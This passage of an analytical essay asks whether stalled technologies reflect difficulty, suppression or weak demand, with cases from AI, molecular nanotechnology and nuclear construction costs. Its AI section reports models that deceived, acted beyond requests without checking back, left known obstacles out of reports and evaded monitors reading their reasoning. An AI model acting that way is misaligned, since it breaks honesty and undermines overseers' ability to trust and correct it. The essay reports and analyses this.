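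President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. This should have been the clearest test, but both data sets end too early to show much. Ending a rule may also have little effect if people have already found ways around it. State and private money had replaced much of the missing federal funding, so even a longer study might find only a small rise.

### Causes that look alike

Regulation can look like difficulty because it raises costs. A biologist who has to run two laboratories to comply with a rule gets fewer results per dollar, although the biology is no harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new safety monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If all of a project's costs rose by 20 per cent, its results per dollar would fall by about 17 per cent. Someone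 who looked only at spending and results would conclude that good ideas had become scarcer.

To tell whether a rule or the technology itself made a project expensive, an investigator can estimate the cost of the steps the rule requires, check whether costs jumped when it took effect, and compare similar projects under lighter rules. Deciding whether a cost is avoidable is harder. A reactor needs a cooling system but may not need a third round of paperwork, and the dispute over why nuclear power became expensive depends largely on such judgements.

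Early failure can make a technology look suppressed. Governments find it easy to ban something that does not work, since no company loses money and few scientists object. People may then blame the ban for a stall that would have happened anyway, as they partly do with human cloning. A ban that rich companies fight hard to prevent is a better sign of suppression, because people with money at stake expect the technology to succeed. Suppression is also more likely if researchers were making progress just before the ban than if they had already begun to leave the field.

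Secret work can look like a stall of any kind. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which had been an exciting new subject three years earlier. Because the leading names had all disappeared from the journals together, he guessed that they were building a bomb rather than that they had lost interest or failed. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

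AI developers also hold back some of their work. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved users. The products on general sale therefore lag behind what the companies can do, so a pause in new products would be weak evidence of a stall. Electricity use, chip deliveries and hiring are harder to hide. Patents help too, since most countries publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it.

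A ban that works everywhere is the hardest case, because it leaves no country where the work is allowed to compare against. An investigator could still compare the banned field with a similar one that the ban does not cover, much as Furman and colleagues used RNA interference as a comparison field. If all progress in mechanosynthesis ended in the year a treaty banned it, while chemists kept improving microscopes and protein design, the treaty would be the likely cause.

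Illegal projects would provide further evidence. Inspectors who raided laboratories and found nearly finished machines would know that the technology was feasible. Heavy spending on enforcement would show that governments believed it was feasible, though they could be mistaken. But governments would probably keep secret what illegal projects had achieved, because that knowledge would be dangerous. After a century of an effective global ban, an outsider might have little to go on except the prior.

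### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions.

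There is a good case for calling this restraint, because the model existed and OpenAI could have sold it. The decision was not suppression in the strict sense, which requires law, force or organised pressure, because OpenAI applied its own standard. But a company's choice can be hard to separate from a government's. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer.

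There is also a good case for calling it difficulty, because the model would have been deceptive even without the standard. Anyone who leaves an assistant to work alone needs it to report honestly what it has done, so OpenAI had partly failed to build what it wanted to sell. Few people would say that a carmaker had suppressed a car by refusing to sell it without working brakes.

Whether the delay shows suppression or difficulty depends on whether an AI system must be trustworthy to count as the technology. OpenAI had a system that could do difficult work and held it back, but it did not yet have one that could also be trusted. The standard was the immediate reason for the delay, and the underlying reason was that the standard was hard to meet.

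The distinction will matter more if a model serves its users well but puts everyone else at risk. Its developer would then have no commercial reason to hold it back, so only the safety standard would prevent its release. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be as rigorous as the evidence for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but OpenAI acknowledges that such rigour is hard to achieve when new behaviour appears at each level of ability. If it proved impossible, a strictly enforced requirement would amount to a permanent ban, even if all its supporters had wanted only a delay.

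Standards may also rise as AI improves. OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment for models with advanced hacking skills, because such a model could do serious harm even without a malicious user. Developers could therefore get better at making AI trustworthy every year and still fall further behind their own requirements.

So far the delays have been short. OpenAI said in August that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model in the series, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

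GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that developers are falling behind, because more capable models pose harder problems and are better at recognising a test. If that is right, OpenAI ended the delay without solving the underlying difficulty, and a stricter standard would have made the delay longer.

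### What to watch in AI and nanotechnology

| What to watch | Reading that suggests difficulty | Reading that suggests suppression or restraint | Reading that suggests lack of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | Keeps growing while abilities level off | Falls where limits apply and grows elsewhere | Falls as AI companies' sales fall |
| AI models that developers keep to themselves | Hardly better than those on sale | Far better, and the gap widens | Few, because customers will not pay for better ones |
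| Laboratories attempting mechanosynthesis | More of them, all stuck at similar points | Close or move after a law or threats | Few, though nothing prevents the work |
| Reactions that a tip can perform reliably | Hardly any new ones despite many attempts | New ones only where the work is legal | New ones whenever somebody pays for the research |

AI spending and abilities were both still rising in late 2026, so there was no general stall to explain. If abilities do level off, the most useful evidence will come from comparing developers with different safety standards. If cautious companies stall while careless ones keep improving, restraint would be the likely cause. Difficulty would be more likely if they all spend more and none improves.

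Data centres offer an earlier, smaller test of suppression, because New York's pause and many local moratoria are due to end by the summer of 2027. A rush of applications in those places, but not in comparable places that never had a moratorium, would show that the rules had been holding back construction. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because developers might have lacked electricity or customers, or might have built elsewhere in the meantime, much as stem-cell scientists found other money before 2009.

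Mechanosynthesis looks more like a neglected field than a suppressed one. No country has banned it, and the researchers in Ottawa have made progress, but so few people have tried that nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The most informative results would be an independent repetition of the Ottawa experiments and a first reliable reaction on diamond.

If ten well-funded laboratories worked on the problem for a decade and could still perform only the four operations known today, Smalley's prediction that the list of possible operations would be very short would look right. If the list grew roughly in proportion to the number of laboratories, a shortage of money and people would better explain the long wait for assemblers, and the history of nanotechnology funding may be partly to blame for that shortage. Suppression would become a serious explanation if a government restricted the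 work and specialists then moved abroad, or if specialists stopped publishing but kept buying microscopes.

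## Two disputed cases: nanotechnology funding and nuclear power

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology say that other scientists took the public money that should have gone into assemblers. Advocates of nuclear power say that regulators made reactors too expensive to build. In both cases, opponents answer that the technology was harder than its supporters admit. Both disputes have a long enough record to check for the signs of difficulty, suppression and lack of demand.

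### Hall's and Drexler's accounts

The American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall makes the accusation most bluntly, in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He blames a "Machiavelli Effect", named after Machiavelli's warning that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who does well under the existing order. *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a Works in Progress article sympathetic to Hall, explains how the effect would have worked. When the US government began funding nanotechnology, researchers who made ultrafine powders and carbon nanotubes rushed to relabel their products as nanotechnology. This gave them a reason to discredit Drexler, whose supporters wanted the same grants.

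Hall thinks mature nanotechnology could arrive in a decade or two if it were pursued with proper urgency. He and Robert Freitas separately estimated that it could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. Hall is not neutral, since he is a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle have also worked.

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler argued that promoters had won public support with his vision of atomically precise manufacturing, then spent the money on nanoscale materials and disowned the vision. In a 2004 paper, he had blamed a broadened definition of the field and a coalition of specialists who misunderstood his idea, distrusted its promise and feared that its dangers would alarm the public. These motives are less cynical than the ones Hall describes, but they would have had the same result.

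*Radical Abundance* also describes how chemists and molecular biologists kept getting better at building precise structures from protein and DNA, usually without calling it nanotechnology. Hostility to Drexler therefore cannot have stopped all progress towards assemblers. It could have done the most harm to mechanosynthesis, which had few other sources of support.

### What happened to the American money

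In January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies. He asked Congress to raise yearly spending from $270 million to $495 million. Spending passed $1 billion a year within about five years, and the total since 2001 now exceeds $40 billion.

An early planning document described nanotechnology as work "at the molecular level, atom by atom", to create large structures. The NNI then adopted a much broader definition, the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covered powders for coatings and anything that contained nanotubes.

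Assemblers also fit the definition, since Merkle's positioning arm would be about 100 nanometres long. According to Fourmilab's review of *Radical Abundance*, a Japanese paper had used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler, in 1974, with an entirely different meaning. The broad definition hurt Drexler's programme by making it compete for funding with thousands of safer proposals. A chemist who promises a better coating in three years will usually win funding over one who promises a first step towards an assembler, even if nobody is hostile to the second chemist.

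Still, the label "nanotechnology" probably brought in money that coatings alone would not have. The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* quotes a senator who compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* quotes a critic of the institute who conceded that if materials scientists had called their work something else, the national programmes might not exist or might have different aims.

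The best evidence of deliberate obstruction concerns the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law in December 2003. An earlier version ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. The final version required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, although chemists had already achieved it. The New Atlantis, which supported Drexler's case for a study, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The alliance represented companies that made more ordinary nanotechnology, but its president mocked the idea of a "devious cabal".

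This was organised pressure, but it achieved little. The National Research Council's study committee considered Drexler's proposals anyway, and in 2006 it recommended experiments. The government's failure to fund those experiments did more damage. Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed, including the basic experiments the committee wanted. In one partial exception, the American military's research agency paid several million dollars from 2008 to a group led by Zyvex Labs, but for hydrogen-removal lithography rather than mechanosynthesis.

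### The British experiments

Britain's main funder of physical science, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), did pay for work of this kind. In January 2007 it held a workshop on the "software control of matter", where scientists devised ways to build things from molecules under computer control. The physicist Richard Jones, a well-known critic of Drexler, directed the workshop. He reported in Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter* that three projects would initially share £1.5 million, though he thought the ideas deserved much more. The eventual total was £2.5 million, according to Foresight Institute's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters*.

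One of the three projects hoped eventually to build an autonomous nanomachine from artificial parts, but its main scientific result was far more modest. According to UKRI's official grant record, *Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines*, researchers in two cities learned to find the same nanoparticle on a sample two centimetres square, a task like finding a football in an area the size of Ireland.

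The most direct test of mechanosynthesis began in October 2008. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group founded by Freitas and Merkle, announced that the EPSRC had awarded Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham £1.53 million over five years to test reactions from their diamond tool set (Nanofactory Collaboration, 2008). Moriarty, who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas, would lead one postdoctoral researcher and four PhD students. A British scientific establishment determined to prevent the work would probably not have funded it.

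The team struggled with diamond almost from the start. They could not see the surface clearly enough to place carbon atoms on it, and ten months of work produced only a few poor images. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is so hard that the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Flat, clean diamond was also much harder to prepare. After about a year the team switched to silicon, where they had more success and learned to flip single pairs of atoms by force alone.

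In *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit* (2015), Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues proposed to go further and build a nanoparticle one atom at a time. Moriarty's group had no experience with its microscopy method in 2008 and had since published 17 papers on it. But nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object this way.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) records Moriarty's optimistic estimate that researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years. He thought anything more advanced was extremely unlikely before then, though probably possible in principle for a narrow range of materials. The obstacles he listed included correcting errors, seeing what one is building and making large quantities quickly. More money would help with all of these, but a change in funding policy would not remove them.

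He also said that researchers needed to control the chemistry at the end of the microscope's tip, which the researchers in Ottawa have since found a way to do. His forecast may therefore be too cautious, but it suggests that Hall's estimate of a decade or two is far too short.

### Why nobody else built an assembler

IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that the stories of back-room politics might be true, but doubted that underfunding explained the lack of experiments. American lobbyists did not control research in Japan, Germany or China, which all had large nanotechnology programmes, and private companies were also free to try.

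Chip-makers had the most obvious reason to pay for assemblers, since Merkle expected them to need atomic precision by about 2010 or 2020. The industry was willing to fund difficult projects for a long time. The Dutch company ASML, for example, spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The industry's choice of a new form of lithography suggests that its engineers saw a way to make that work but no way to build an assembler.

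However, a company has little reason to pay for an early experiment if the main reward is decades away and rivals can read the results. Other countries mostly adopted the same broad definition of nanotechnology, and their scientists read the same journals, in which a Nobel laureate had called assemblers impossible. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence that assemblers are too hard to build than independent failures would be. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found little explicit attention to the subject in universities, while work on DNA structures and probe microscopes was thriving.

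A fair test would have been cheap. Moriarty's grant was worth about $3 million, or $600,000 a year. Ten groups of that size would have cost $60 million over ten years. Giving each group five times as much would raise the total to $300 million, still less than 1 per cent of what the NNI has spent. Works in Progress calculates that if nanotechnology had even a 1 per cent chance of doubling the world's output, bringing it forward by one year would be worth about $1 trillion. If that figure is a thousand times too high, the benefit would still be about $1 billion, more than the test would have cost.

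Nobody has run such a test. Moriarty's five-person team gave up on diamond after a year, and the most serious attempt since is by the company in Ottawa. Public funders have continued to support related research. University of Nottingham's *Prof Philip Moriarty awarded 2.2M EPSRC Fellowship grant* describes a 2020–2025 project to teach an AI-controlled microscope to build magnetic structures atom by atom. Cavendish Laboratory's *ERC Synergy Grant for nanomachinery project using light to manipulate DNA nanostructures* (2025) reports a European grant for machines made of DNA with light-driven polymer "muscles".

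Neglect best explains why there have been so few experiments, since funders preferred work with quicker results. Organised pressure contributed less, through the lost study and any effect the attacks on Drexler had on young scientists. Technical difficulty best explains why there is no assembler. If the NNI had funded ten groups from 2001, researchers might have reached the Ottawa results years earlier, but they would still have had to scale up from a few atoms to hundreds of millions. It is unclear how many good proposals American agencies rejected, or how many scientists never applied because they expected rejection.

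### How American reactors became expensive

Nuclear reactors exist and work, unlike assemblers, so the dispute is about their cost. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that American construction costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

Most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total amount ever built doubles. Planners commonly assume a rate of 1 to 10 per cent for reactors. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculated the actual rate from 107 American plants and got minus 115 per cent, which means the cost more than doubled each time capacity doubled. After three doublings, a cost of $100 would fall to $83 at a learning rate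 of 6 per cent, but rise to $994 at minus 115 per cent.

An average like this could hide falling costs for particular designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the first collapse in American orders for nuclear plants. Demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, a rate at which it doubles every ten years. It then grew at less than half that rate, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Many people blame the collapse on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979, and on the stricter rules that followed. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical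 construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident.

### Whether costs rise everywhere

If nuclear plants are inherently hard to build cheaply, costs should have risen in most countries. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) tested this with data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. They found that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more mildly in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. Their results are summarised in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power and employed Lovering and Nordhaus.

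Critics first objected that Lovering and her co-authors used the "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues replied in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that interest makes up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Delays greatly increase the interest. If a utility borrows at 8 per cent and spends the money evenly, interest adds about 22 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and 64 per cent if it takes 12.

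The data also had weaknesses. Koomey and colleagues argue that the French figures leave out €33 billion of the reactors' true €106 billion cost. The argument depends most on South Korea, the only country where overnight costs fell in the modern era. Its figures came from the utility that owns the reactors, and no independent auditor had checked them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the paper gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 26 and 28 in different places. Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could inspect the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but this does not verify the South Korean utility's figures.

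The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The critics are right that costs rose almost everywhere, but Koomey and colleagues themselves say that each country's trend depends on its institutions and laws. By Liu and colleagues' figures, costs rose at least twofold in France and about tenfold in the United States. The physics is the same in both countries, so something else must explain most of the difference. It could be rules, management or how the industry was organised.

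Differences within one country support the same conclusion. St Lucie 2, in Florida, was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, but its owner finished it in six years for a fairly competitive price. Other American plants under the same regulator took far longer and cost far more.

France is better evidence of difficulty. Its government strongly supported nuclear power and a single state-owned utility built the plants, yet costs still rose. Other large structures built on site also tend to go over budget. Gilbert and colleagues report an average overrun of 117 per cent for reactors, compared with 71 per cent for hydroelectric dams, 8 per cent for wind farms and 1 per cent for solar plants. Dams have no nuclear regulator, so much of the problem probably comes from the general difficulty of large, complicated building projects.

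### Safety rules, site work and design

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure directly why reactor costs rose. They first compared the estimated cost of a standard American reactor in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 per cent of the increase, although the reactor design had not changed. A 1988 government account attributed the increase to new safety rules, but also to poor planning, constant rework and low morale. It did not specify how much each contributed.

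To get separate figures, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. Its direct cost (materials and labour) more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause of the increase | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Design changes | 30% |
| Safety inspections and checks that slowed work on site | 30% |
| Other falls in site productivity | 40% |

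The 30 per cent for safety checks underestimates what safety cost, because designers also made some changes for safety. The newest design in the study, for example, cools itself in an emergency without pumps or operators. This requires a gap for air to flow between the steel shell and the concrete, so the steel had to be five times as thick. If every design change had been for safety, the share would rise to 60 per cent. But the designers also wanted a simpler plant that was easier to build, so the true figure is probably between the two.

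These shares also depend on judgement, because Eash-Gates and colleagues used patents, papers and surveys to decide what caused each change. The containment building accounts for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost. Even so, the figures put a rough limit on what deregulation could achieve. Suppose a containment building cost $100 million in 1976 and $220 million in 2017. Removing all the delay from safety checks would save 30 per cent of the increase, or $36 million, and the building would still cost 84 per cent more than in 1976.

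Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel installed per hour of work in nuclear construction fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity also fell in American construction as a whole, but the decline was five to six times as fast in nuclear work. The worst drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the new rules contributed. But a survey at six plants found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. It attributed 27 per cent of the lost time to shortages of materials and tools, which are hard to blame on the regulator.

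### Evidence from recent reactors

Several countries have recently built the same two designs, the European EPR and the American AP1000, which makes comparison easier.

| Reactor | Country | Design | Construction began | First power to the grid | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 | Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| Taishan 1 | China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
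| Sanmen 1 | China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |

Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years, but their first EPR and AP1000 reactors took longer, so both designs were hard to build at first even in a country with experienced workers and strong government support. The EPR then took almost twice as long in Europe as in China. The AP1000 took only about a year longer in the United States than in China, but the two new reactors at Vogtle cost around $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

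The French company EDF is building two more EPRs at Hinkley Point in England. It said in 2024 that British regulations had required 7,000 changes to the design, adding 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. EDF has an interest in blaming regulators. Flamanville did not need the British changes, and by EDF's figures it still cost about four times the original estimate.

China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that reactors must get more expensive. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and stayed largely stable afterwards, even though China added advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation, cheap state loans and good construction management, but warn that exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable. CSIS's *China's Nuclear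 Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that China has seven reactors of its standard Hualong One design in operation, 16 under construction and 18 more approved. In December 2025, *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* (Aris, 2025) reported 26 reactors of all kinds under construction in China and none in the United States.

The United States is now trying to loosen its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Demand has also returned, because technology companies want electricity for AI data centres. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. It is too early to tell whether faster decisions will make reactors cheaper, since they shorten the wait before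 construction but don't improve productivity on site.

Safety rules probably account for between a third and a half of the rise in American costs, and the difficulty of running enormous building projects accounts for most of the rest. Lack of demand explains many of the early cancellations better than it explains the rise in costs. Few of the rules amount to suppression, because most of the people who wrote them wanted to make reactors safe rather than get rid of them. Some other countries did suppress nuclear power. Austria finished a reactor in 1978 but never switched it on, because 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it, and Germany closed its last reactors by law in 2023.

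The largest uncertainty is how much of the lost productivity the rules caused indirectly. When workers wait for an inspector, a researcher can attribute the lost time to regulation. But workers who have to rebuild the same wall repeatedly may also stop caring how fast they work, and no accounting system records whether the inspector or the manager was responsible.
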